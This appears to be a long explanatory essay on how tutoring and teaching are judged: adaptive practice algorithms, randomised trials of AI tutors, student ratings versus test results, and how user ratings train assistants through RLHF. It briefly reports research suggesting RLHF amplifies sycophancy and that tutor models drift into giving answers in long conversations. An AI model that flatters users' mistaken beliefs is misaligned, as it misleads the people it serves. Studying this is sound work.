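Here *a* is the chance that practice makes a temporary word permanent, and *b* is the chance that it makes an unknown word permanent in one step. Planning the whole session would have taken too much computing time, so the algorithm looked only one turn ahead.

To see how much the choice of reward matters, suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.1, and practice has a 0.4 chance of making an unknown word temporary. A student certainly knows *Geld* (money) permanently and certainly doesn't know *Ecke* (corner). *Fluss* (river) is 90% likely to be temporary and 10% likely to be unknown.

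| Word | Chance of a right answer now | Chance of going from unknown to known | Chance of becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geld* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Fluss* | 90% | 5% | 37% |
| *Ecke* | 0% | 50% | 10% |

An algorithm rewarded for right answers in practice would choose *Geld*, which teaches the student nothing. One designed to prepare the student for a test in the next few minutes would choose *Ecke*. Atkinson's algorithm would choose *Fluss*, a word the student can probably translate today but would otherwise forget by next week. All three could use the same accurate model of memory and still teach differently, because they have different goals.

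#### How good was the algorithm?

The winning algorithm needed five parameters for each of the 84 words, 420 in all, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study with the same lists. The version without separate estimates for each word did slightly worse than students who chose for themselves.

*Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972) warns more broadly against giving learners complete control because they aren't particularly good at deciding what to study. It describes the same experiment but leaves out the weaker algorithm, which makes the students look less capable than they do when all four groups are compared. They beat random order by 20 percentage points, and only an algorithm with detailed data on every word did better.

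The article also shows that choosing a reward can mean choosing between students. A first-grade class had a fixed amount of time on a computer reading program, and Atkinson calculated how best to share it. The calculation used a formula for each child's reading score at the end of the year:

score = α − β × e^(−γt)

The score rises with computer time, t, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. The other three numbers, which differ from child to child, represent the highest score the child could reach, how far below that score the child would be without the program, and how quickly the child improves.

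The formula predicted that maximising the class average would raise it by 15% compared with equal shares, but would also increase the variance of the scores by about 15%, since the fastest learners would move far ahead. Maximising the number of children at grade level would lower the average. Atkinson preferred to maximise the average without letting the variance grow, which would raise the average by 8% and cut the variance by 6%. No school had yet tried any of the plans.

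### GPT-4 in Turkish high schools

Students had to answer the questions that Atkinson's computer chose. A chatbot can answer questions for students, so a high practice score may show only that the software can do mathematics.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with input from teachers and instructions to guide students with hints. The control group had only the textbook and their notes. All the students then took an exam on the material without AI.

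| Compared with the control group | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentage changes in average grades, so they can't be compared directly with effects measured in standard deviations. For example, if the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice, the other two averages would have been about 44 and 68.

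Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" on the practice problems and didn't learn enough of the mathematics to manage without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, students who used AI, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

The hints in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but the students who got them learned no more than students with a textbook. A school that judged GPT Tutor by practice grades would have thought it more than doubled achievement. The measure fails more seriously here than with GPT Base, because the hints were a sensible design and nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt the grades.

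### Losses after a single session

Two papers from 2026 report similar losses among adults after much shorter use of AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 17% lower than the other half, a difference of 0.74 SD. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

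Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked:

| How the developer used AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
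| Relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

Developers in both the best and the fourth-best groups let the assistant write the code, but those in the best group then tried to understand it, which took about four and a half minutes more. Only 26 people used AI, so each group's average comes from a handful of developers. Those who tried to understand the code may also have been more curious, and might have done better under any conditions.

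In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger online experiments. Participants solved a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

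| Experiment | Solved with no AI: AI group | Solved with no AI: control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. As a result, they excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment is more believable because they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap was smaller there, at six percentage points, or 0.20 SD.

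The evidence on giving up is less consistent. In the reading experiment, participants who had used AI skipped 8% of the final problems, while the others skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment, those who had used AI skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It's also unclear how much this effect has to do with learning. American adults have studied fractions before, and 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them forget. The AI group had less warm-up and then lost a tool they had come to expect. Their payment was also fixed regardless of their answers, and a student facing an exam might have tried harder. All the tests came immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

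### Trials in which AI helped

Other trials found that students did better on their own after using AI. One involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools and took place on Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi describe the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Some students always received a prewritten hint for that mistake. Others entered a text chat, which the platform randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the student saw it. The student then retried the same question and later moved on to the next unit.

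| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the same question | Right on the next unit's first question |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

In the first column, which is close to practice performance, human tutoring is 26 percentage points better than a written hint. On a new topic, the advantage was under five points. The ranking stayed the same, but the immediate result greatly exaggerated the difference.

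Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the new topic than students with human tutors. The 95% credible interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so LearnLM was probably ahead. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain. A question from the next unit is a better measure of learning than a second attempt at the same question, but it came from the same platform, and the trial had no test weeks later. The trial also didn't test how LearnLM would do alone, because supervising tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of its messages.

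*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that ordinary chatbots prevent learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and they had a standard version of ChatGPT already open on their computers, which had not been told to hold back answers.

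The group with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. Cheating may explain some of this difference, since more students in the AI group admitted breaking the test rules. When Contractor and Reyes left out rule-breakers, the effect was between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how they identified them. Nobody broke the rules in a second session about a week later, when the AI group was still ahead by 0.21 SD on a new test and 0.24 SD on a new essay, though neither result quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.068 and 0.083).

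The students who had been allowed to use AI also judged its benefits quite well. They guessed that it had added 3.0 percentage points to their second test score, close to the measured 3.9. Students without access guessed that it would have added 25.5 points. The AI users' accuracy differs from the over-optimism in Turkey, so using AI doesn't always leave people with an inflated idea of what they have learned.

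Other experiments support the Middlebury results. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a mean benefit of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) report a learning gain of 17% for adults and students who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that Kestin and colleagues found that an AI tutor designed for a university physics course outperformed active learning in class.

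### What separates help from harm

The most obvious difference between these trials is whether students used AI to get answers or to understand the material. In the second fractions experiment, students who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT do the writing produced essays 1.50 SD better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. Only 9% of AI users, probably six or seven people, had ChatGPT do the writing, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain.

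People chose how to use AI in all these comparisons, and those who ask for answers may already be less interested in learning. Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, steering students away from having AI do the work raised later test scores. The gain was 0.18 SD for GPT Tutor over GPT Base and ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 SD in the other three. In one of the remaining two, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, students who got written advice pasted questions into the chatbot less, but their exam scores didn't rise.

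Hints usually work better than answers, but the tutor has to give the right ones. GPT Tutor used input from teachers, and LearnLM received the full question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. A general chatbot told only to "give hints" has to infer all of this.

Hints can also go on too long. When the human supervisors edited LearnLM's messages, they most often did so to adjust the pace before a student lost patience (44% of cases). One tutor described students who had already understood the problem and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain their reasoning. A rule that always forbids answers would make this problem worse than a flexible rule like the Taipei chatbot's, which allowed answers after a real effort.

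Another difference is what students did with the time that AI saved. Everyone in the Middlebury study had 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. Their instructions said the main task was to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for good test scores. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes describe, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well as them.

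This suggests that the same chatbot could help in one class and harm in another, depending on whether the assignment rewards learning or just finished work. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites surveys of American science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

A developer also has to check that the safeguards keep working in longer conversations. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested 11 language models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. On average, the models made teaching errors that the benchmark counts as harmful in 17.7% of single replies, but in 77.8% of longer conversations. Most were fairly small models with public weights, so the best current systems may do better. The benchmark rates the replies and doesn't measure what students learn from them. Even so, a developer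 who tests only a tutor's first reply could easily miss that it supplies the answer later in the conversation.

Ordinary usage records won't reveal the damage either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can observe what millions of people do with AI, but not what those people become able to do without it. In the Turkish trial, practice records would have shown higher grades with both chatbots, and only the exam showed that one of them had left students worse off.

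## Ratings by students and experts compared with measured learning

It is also easy to ask students whether a lesson helped as soon as it ends. AI companies ask users a similar question when they collect ratings to help train assistants, but they can rarely give those users an exam afterward. Education researchers can, and they have compared students' opinions with test results for decades. In the trials of AI tutoring, students who used AI overestimated their learning in Turkey but judged it quite accurately at Middlebury.

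### Physics students who felt they had learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching large introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the passive version, an experienced lecturer explained the material and solved problems while students watched. In the active version, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor went through them. The researchers assigned students to the two versions at random, gave everyone the same handouts, and swapped the groups for a second topic. After each class, students filled in a short survey about how much they had learned and then took a test.

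Students scored higher on the test after the active class but felt they had learned less. Louis Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". A department that chose between the two methods using the survey would have picked the one from which students learned less.

The students' ratings may still have contained some information about learning. Suppose that, within each class, students who rate their learning one point higher also score five points higher on the test. The active class as a whole scores ten points higher than the lecture class but rates its learning half a point lower. The ratings would then be a fair guide to which students in a class learned most, but they would rank the two classes in the wrong order. A good correlation between ratings and scores among students taught the same way therefore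 doesn't show that ratings can be used to choose a teaching method.

Deslauriers and colleagues suggested three reasons for the result, which the Australian National University summarises in *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*. Students may mistake the ease of following a good lecture for understanding. Beginners are also poor judges of how well they know a subject. And students may take the struggle of solving a problem as a sign that the class is going badly, when it is part of how they learn. This fits Bjork's account of desirable difficulties.

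The effect may fade as students get used to active classes. The students in the experiment had little experience of such classes at college, according to a summary from Boise State. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course the team had converted to active learning. This is the opposite of the result for single classes, but there was no comparison group, and other changes to those courses may have raised the evaluations.

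TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* advises teachers to "sell" active learning by telling students that the struggle is a sign of deep learning. This may well persuade students to stay with a better method. But if it works, a teacher can also raise the ratings without changing the teaching.

### Medical students who noticed the benefit

The researchers expected the same result with other students because, as The Teaching Professor reports, they thought the underlying psychology wasn't specific to physics or to well-prepared students. A later experiment with a very similar survey found the opposite.

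Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, studied 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine. Each student had a lecture on one topic and an interactive session on another, with high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms randomly assigned to the two formats. Both formats used the same slides, cases and questions. In the lecture, the instructor talked through each multiple-choice question. In the interactive session, teams of four to six students had a minute or two to discuss each question and choose an answer before the instructor explained it. Three faculty members who hadn't seen the lesson materials wrote the tests.

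The survey asked students whether they had enjoyed the session, felt they had learned a great deal, found the instructor effective, and wished all their courses were taught that way. Boedeker and colleagues adapted these questions from the Harvard survey and combined the four answers into a single score for the "feeling of learning". The score therefore partly measures enjoyment and looks much like a customer rating.

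Students scored 0.27 SD higher on the test after the interactive session (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.47), and their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD higher. The average rating therefore favoured the better method. But when Boedeker and colleagues divided students by their first-year grades, the two measures matched less well:

| Students | Effect on test score | Effect on feeling of learning |
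|---|---|---|
| Upper half by earlier grades | 0.05 SD | 0.48 SD |
| Lower half by earlier grades | 0.48 SD | 0.64 SD |

The stronger students felt they had learned much more in the interactive session, but their test scores hardly changed. The weaker students' feeling of learning rose by a similar amount, and their test scores rose substantially. Each half had only about 73 students, so the estimates are rough, and the stronger students may have made a modest gain that the test missed. Still, both groups seem to have been responding mostly to something other than how much they learned, such as finding it more pleasant to talk to classmates than to sit through a lecture.

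The difference from Harvard may come from how hard the active classes were. Students had two minutes for discussion before getting the answer, which left little time to struggle. The Baylor students had also spent part of their first year learning in teams, so the format wasn't new to them.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in college classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The study did not assign students to classes at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways, and the paper links the gap to how well instructors ran the activities. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomised tutorial groups to a statistics workshop that used either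 an experiment the students had just taken part in or ready-made data. Students in the hands-on version had greater knowledge and confidence but did not give better evaluations, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

Ratings can therefore favour the better method, favour the worse one or fail to distinguish them. In these studies, the result seems to depend on how the better method feels to students while they use it.

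### Course evaluations and exam scores

Universities ask students to rate their courses at the end of term and use the averages to help decide whom to hire and promote. Researchers usually test these ratings with multisection studies, which compare sections of one large course that have different instructors but take the same exam. If students can recognise good teaching, the sections that give higher ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

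*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (Cohen, 1981) combined 41 such studies of 68 courses. The average correlation with exam scores was 0.43 for instructor ratings and 0.47 for course ratings. Cohen read this as strong support for using ratings to measure teaching, and the paper became the main evidence for doing so.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed the evidence and concluded that student ratings and learning are not related. Studies with few sections showed large correlations, but studies with many showed little or none. They attributed the earlier average correlations to these small studies and to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave others unpublished.

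In a study of ten sections, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual level, while in a study of 100 sections it only has to reach 0.20. If significant results are more likely to be published, the published small studies will show strong correlations even when the true correlation is zero. An average that gives those studies much weight will be too high.

Clayson (2009) noted in *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* that researchers did not generally agree on whether student evaluations were valid. Clayson's meta-analysis found a small average relationship between evaluations and learning, which tended to be weaker when researchers measured learning more objectively.

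#### What defenders reply

The positive results may arise because lenient instructors get good ratings by giving good marks. Cohen's review has evidence for and against this. The correlation was stronger when an outside evaluator marked the exams, whereas we would expect it to be weaker if instructors' generous marking produced it. But the correlation was also stronger when students knew their final grades before they rated the instructor, so they may have been rating their grades as well as the teaching.

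Defenders can also point out that a section's average exam score is a noisy measure of its instructor. Suppose that instructors' real effects on learning have a standard deviation of 0.1 SD and that each section has 25 students. Chance differences between students would then shift section averages by about 0.2 SD, so even a perfect measure of teaching would correlate with those averages at only about 0.45.

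This is a good reason not to expect high correlations, but it is a weaker explanation for why the largest studies find correlations near zero. It also makes Cohen's correlation of 0.43 harder to believe, because on those assumptions students would have to judge teaching almost perfectly to produce it. More likely, something else raised the figure, such as publication bias or keen students choosing the popular instructors.

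Another defence of student ratings is that they measure satisfaction, even if they don't measure learning. The ICE Blog's *#KeyLIMEpodcast 125*, a medical education podcast that discusses Uttl and colleagues' paper, suggests calling them "learner satisfaction" instead of "teacher evaluation". Satisfaction matters because bored or unhappy students may drop the subject. But a university that treats ratings this way needs another method for deciding which instructors teach well.

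### Students assigned to professors at random

Most multisection studies can't rule out that better students choose certain instructors, and they don't follow students after the course ends. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take a fixed series of later courses. The researchers could therefore compare how students who had taken introductory mathematics with different professors did in the courses that built on it.

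The data covered 12,568 students between 1997 and 2007, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Student teaching evaluations are effective but not in the way you think*. Most universities could not run such a study, because their students drop out, change majors and choose different courses.

When a professor's students did well in the introductory mathematics course, they tended to do worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Orzel describes this negative correlation as small in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*. Students of professors with more experience and higher academic rank scored lower in the introductory course but higher in later ones. Student evaluations were a good guide to performance in the current course but a poor guide to performance in later courses.

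A plausible explanation is that some professors, particularly inexperienced ones, taught closely to the exam, while others spent time on ideas that the exam didn't cover but later courses required. Students can tell whether a professor is helping them with next week's exam, but if they have never taken engineering, it is much harder for them to tell whether they are learning calculus well enough to use it there.

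In the Harvard physics classes, the ratings disagreed with a test given the same day, so the test exposed the problem. At the Air Force Academy, the ratings and the exam agreed, but both were misleading about later results. If a tutoring company found that students' ratings matched their scores on an end-of-lesson test, neither would necessarily confirm the other, because both might reward the same short-term help.

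Evaluations may instead have matched current results because students who were getting good marks gave higher ratings, whatever the cause of those marks. The result also comes from one military college with an unusually rigid curriculum. But random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a typical multisection study, and the study measures something closer to what a university wants from an introductory course.

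### AI tools at 19 universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI tools with 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The trial measured both course evaluations and exam results. Most classes were in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply chains. Instructors designed their own tools, with technical help from the researchers. Common choices were coaches that asked students questions instead of giving answers, practice tutors, and simulated clients or managers for students to interview.

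The researchers randomly assigned some classes to use the tools immediately and others to wait a term. They then compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier years:

effect = (change in classes with AI) − (change in classes still waiting)

They measured learning with exams on which students couldn't use AI, typically supervised and on paper. They measured satisfaction with the universities' own course evaluations, and engagement with whatever records each class kept, such as attendance or homework completed.

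| Outcome | Effect by class | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | 0.26 SD | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Satisfaction | −0.10 SD | −0.29 to 0.10 |
| Engagement | −0.05 SD | −0.27 to 0.16 |

Giving each student equal weight, instead of each class, produced an effect of 0.32 SD on exam scores and barely changed the other results.

The data don't establish that satisfaction stayed flat or fell while learning rose, because the interval for the change in satisfaction runs from a fall of 0.29 SD to a rise of 0.10 SD. If course evaluations normally rise by 0.3 SD when learning rises by 1 SD, a learning gain of 0.26 SD should raise satisfaction by about 0.08 SD, which is inside that interval. The result is therefore compatible with a weak positive link between satisfaction and learning, no link, or a negative one.

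A dean who looked only at the evaluations would have seen no reason to keep tools that had probably raised exam scores by a worthwhile amount.

Students were much more positive when asked directly about the tools. In an anonymous survey of the classes with AI, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved their educational experience as said the tools had made it worse. This agrees with the exam results, but only 2,019 of 4,898 students replied, and the survey had no comparison group. Students often like extra help, so they might have been just as positive about tools that taught them nothing.

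The survey also suggests that students' opinions of the tools partly reflected their opinions of the course. Students who thought the tools had helped rated the statement that they had learned a lot at 4.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for those who thought the tools had made things worse. Good tools may have helped some students learn more, but students who enjoy a course are also likely to rate everything in it highly. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

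Asking students more specific questions about a tutor can produce more useful answers. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) followed 309 students who had an AI tutor in a cybersecurity course. The students liked having help at any hour but reported that the tutor became less useful as the material got harder, which an overall score would have hidden. Records of their work offer some support for this report. On introductory material, students who asked the tutor focused questions completed about as many challenges as those who mostly pasted in their code and errors. On the most advanced material, the focused group's completion rate was 14.3 percentage points higher. However, the study didn't assign students to a style of use, and because they had the tutor's help while they worked, it didn't measure what they could do alone.

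Not every AI tutor produces the benefit found in the 19-university trial. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, another randomised trial from 2026, with 2,379 undergraduates, reports that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. The universities in the larger trial therefore couldn't have assumed that the tools would help and needed a way to find out.

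### StudentBench and its expert judges

The studies so far compare two or three kinds of teaching, or professors who differ in many ways. To find out whether ratings can identify the best AI tutor, researchers need many tutors, a common test and judgments of each tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) combined all three, using data collected in the summer of 2026. Handshake AI funded the work, recruited participants through its careers platform and paid them $50 each.

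The analysis covers 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 24. Each took a 27-question test modelled on the mathematical or verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. They reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, spent an hour on a randomly assigned activity, and took a second test with new questions. Some had an AI tutor, some had an experienced human tutor over video, and a control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.

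| Condition | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Control | 7.8 |
| Human tutor | 14.9 |
| AI tutors, lowest to highest | 12.1 to 16.0 |

After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained 6.15 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), equivalent to between one and a half and two more correct answers. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall, but not on the verbal section. The control group did no GRE practice during the hour, so some of the benefit may have come from practice rather than tutoring.

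#### Clear preferences, similar gains

In a second study, 51 experts on the GRE compared pairs of lesson plans, including the practice problems, that different AI tutors had written for the same student. They didn't know which model had written which plan. Northcutt and colleagues turned 2,028 of these reviews into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise choices. It gives each tutor a score θ, and predicts the chance that an expert prefers tutor a's plan to tutor b's:

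chance of preferring a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θa − θb)))

The chance is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if a's score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher.

The experts clearly preferred some tutors to others, and for most pairs of tutors the confidence intervals around their scores didn't overlap. Anthropic's Opus models did particularly well. On lesson planning, Opus 5's score differed significantly from those of 9 of the 12 other tutors.

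A test found no significant difference in learning gains among the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections. The p-value was 0.755 after correction for running three such tests, and would be at least 0.25 without it. Despite its success with the experts, Opus 5 came tenth, with an average gain of 12.6 points. An older Opus model came first, with 16.0. These rankings mean little because the uncertainty in each tutor's average is more than two points either way.

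This doesn't show that the experts were bad judges, because no rating can predict which tutor teaches best if they all teach about equally well. The tutors' average measured gains had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.2. By a rough calculation, the tutors' true effects had a standard deviation of only about half a point. Even if the experts had known those effects exactly, their scores would probably have had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the measured gains.

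Expert comparisons are also much more precise than measurements of learning gains. Experts see two plans for the same student side by side, and thousands of their judgments reveal even a slight preference. Gains vary by about 16 points from one student to the next, so random variation can easily hide a difference between tutors. Detecting a one-point difference reliably would have required about 3,600 students per tutor, but the study had about 160. A developer who ranked tutors by expert preference would get a clear answer quickly, but the ranking might reflect differences that don't affect learning.

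The experts' scores did predict how often students pressed a button to dispute a tutor's answer to a practice problem. Students disputed fewer answers from the tutors whose problems the experts preferred, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 across 11 tutors. Students disputed GPT-5.4 mini's answers most often, including about 11% of its mathematics answers, yet the students who had that tutor gained 13.0 points, close to the average. Accurate answers are still worth having, but mistakes at that rate seem to have done little harm in an hour of practice. Disputing an answer may also help students, because they have to think about why it is wrong.

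Experts judged the plans and the problems in them but never saw the lessons that followed. The researchers scored the conversations with six automatic rules drawn from research on teaching, which checked, for example, whether the tutor asked the student to explain something or to attempt a problem early on. Opus 5 met 89% of the rules on average, while the human tutors met 61%, less than any of the AI tutors. But the human tutors' students gained more than the students of nine of the 12 AI tutors. Comparing the scores is unfair to the human tutors, who spoke aloud while the AI tutors typed, so the rules may have missed much of what they did. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a tutor by counting features of good teaching in a transcript.

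#### Messages and helpfulness ratings

Companies also judge products by how much people use them. In StudentBench, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster (the correlation between reply time and number of messages was −0.81). But the number of messages a tutor received correlated only weakly with its students' average gain (0.20), and with 12 tutors a correlation that small could easily be chance.

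Northcutt and colleagues did find that, among individual students in the mathematics section, ten more messages were associated with about half an extra practice problem solved at the first attempt, and ten more problems solved with a gain of 5.6 points. Multiplied together, these figures imply that ten extra messages are associated with a gain of about 0.3 points through extra practice. Even if the whole link is causal, which the study can't show, a developer who worked to increase the number of messages would improve learning very little.

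After the lesson and before the second test, every student with an AI tutor also answered the question "How helpful was your tutor conversation for your learning?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-rated tutor averaged 4.33, and its ratings were significantly higher than those of six of the other 11. The students' ratings, like the experts' preferences, therefore distinguished between some of the tutors, while the learning gains did not.

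We don't yet know whether the ratings tracked learning at all. Northcutt and colleagues published each tutor's average rating but no correlation between ratings and gains. Comparing the 12 averages would tell us little because the gains were so similar. It would be more useful to compare the 2,139 individual sessions, each of which has a rating and two test scores. If students who learned more from the same tutor gave it higher ratings, that would be good evidence that they can sense their own progress. It wouldn't show that their ratings could identify the better tutor, for the same reason as in the physics classes. It would also apply only to immediate gains on GRE questions, because the students took the second test straight after the lesson and no later test.

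## How user ratings become a training signal

In StudentBench, a student's rating had no effect on the tutor. But a company that collects ratings of its assistant can use them to change how the assistant answers everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the assistant against a reward model.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Companies draw on at least four kinds of judgement:

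| Signal | Who judges | When | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A person hired to compare replies | Straight after reading them | Both replies and a set of guidelines, but not what the user does next |
| Thumbs or emoji | The user | Usually straight after reading | One reply, and the user's own reason for asking |
| Choice between two replies | The user | Before the conversation continues | Both replies, and the user's own reason for asking |
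| Return visits and other behaviour | Nobody, since the company infers an opinion | Minutes to weeks later | The user may have seen how the advice turned out, but the company sees only the visit |

Paid raters can have expertise, training and time to check facts, but they have to guess what the user needed. Users know what they needed, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, which puts them in much the same position as a student rating a physics lecture.

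*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own questions, but doesn't test this. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the reply that repeats it, while a separate rater is less likely to share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, it applies to every thumbs-up and every choice a user makes between two replies.

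Few users rate a chatbot's responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Data on return visits covers every user, but people come back for many reasons, including habit and a problem that the first answer didn't solve.

Ratings and return visits are somewhat correlated, though neither measures whether the answers were good. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots may still be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

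### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, with the same formula that StudentBench applied to lesson plans. Here the scores are rewards, and the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. StudentBench gave each tutor a single score, whereas a reward model is a neural network that can score any reply to any question. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers fit it by minimising

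loss = −log(predicted chance of the choice that the person made)

Suppose a rater chose A, but the network gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.4. This means it gave A only a 45% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.80. Training adjusts the network to raise A's reward relative to B's, and repeats this process over many comparisons. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every reply to a question would not change the loss.

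A thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so developers can train a classifier to predict the chance that a reply will get a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the reward.

Either way, the score reflects how often people prefer a reply, not how much the difference matters. Rejecting a reply for a clumsy sentence counts as one loss, and so does rejecting a reply for recommending a dangerous dose of medicine.

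### Training the assistant

The assistant starts out with some probability of giving each possible reply. Training changes those probabilities to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's replies. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for replies like those people have judged. A smaller β lets the assistant differ more from the original model.

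The best solution has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gets there by rewriting the objective as

β × log Z − β × divergence from the solution

The first part doesn't depend on the new model. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the new model matches the solution, so no other model can do better. Real training only approximates this result.

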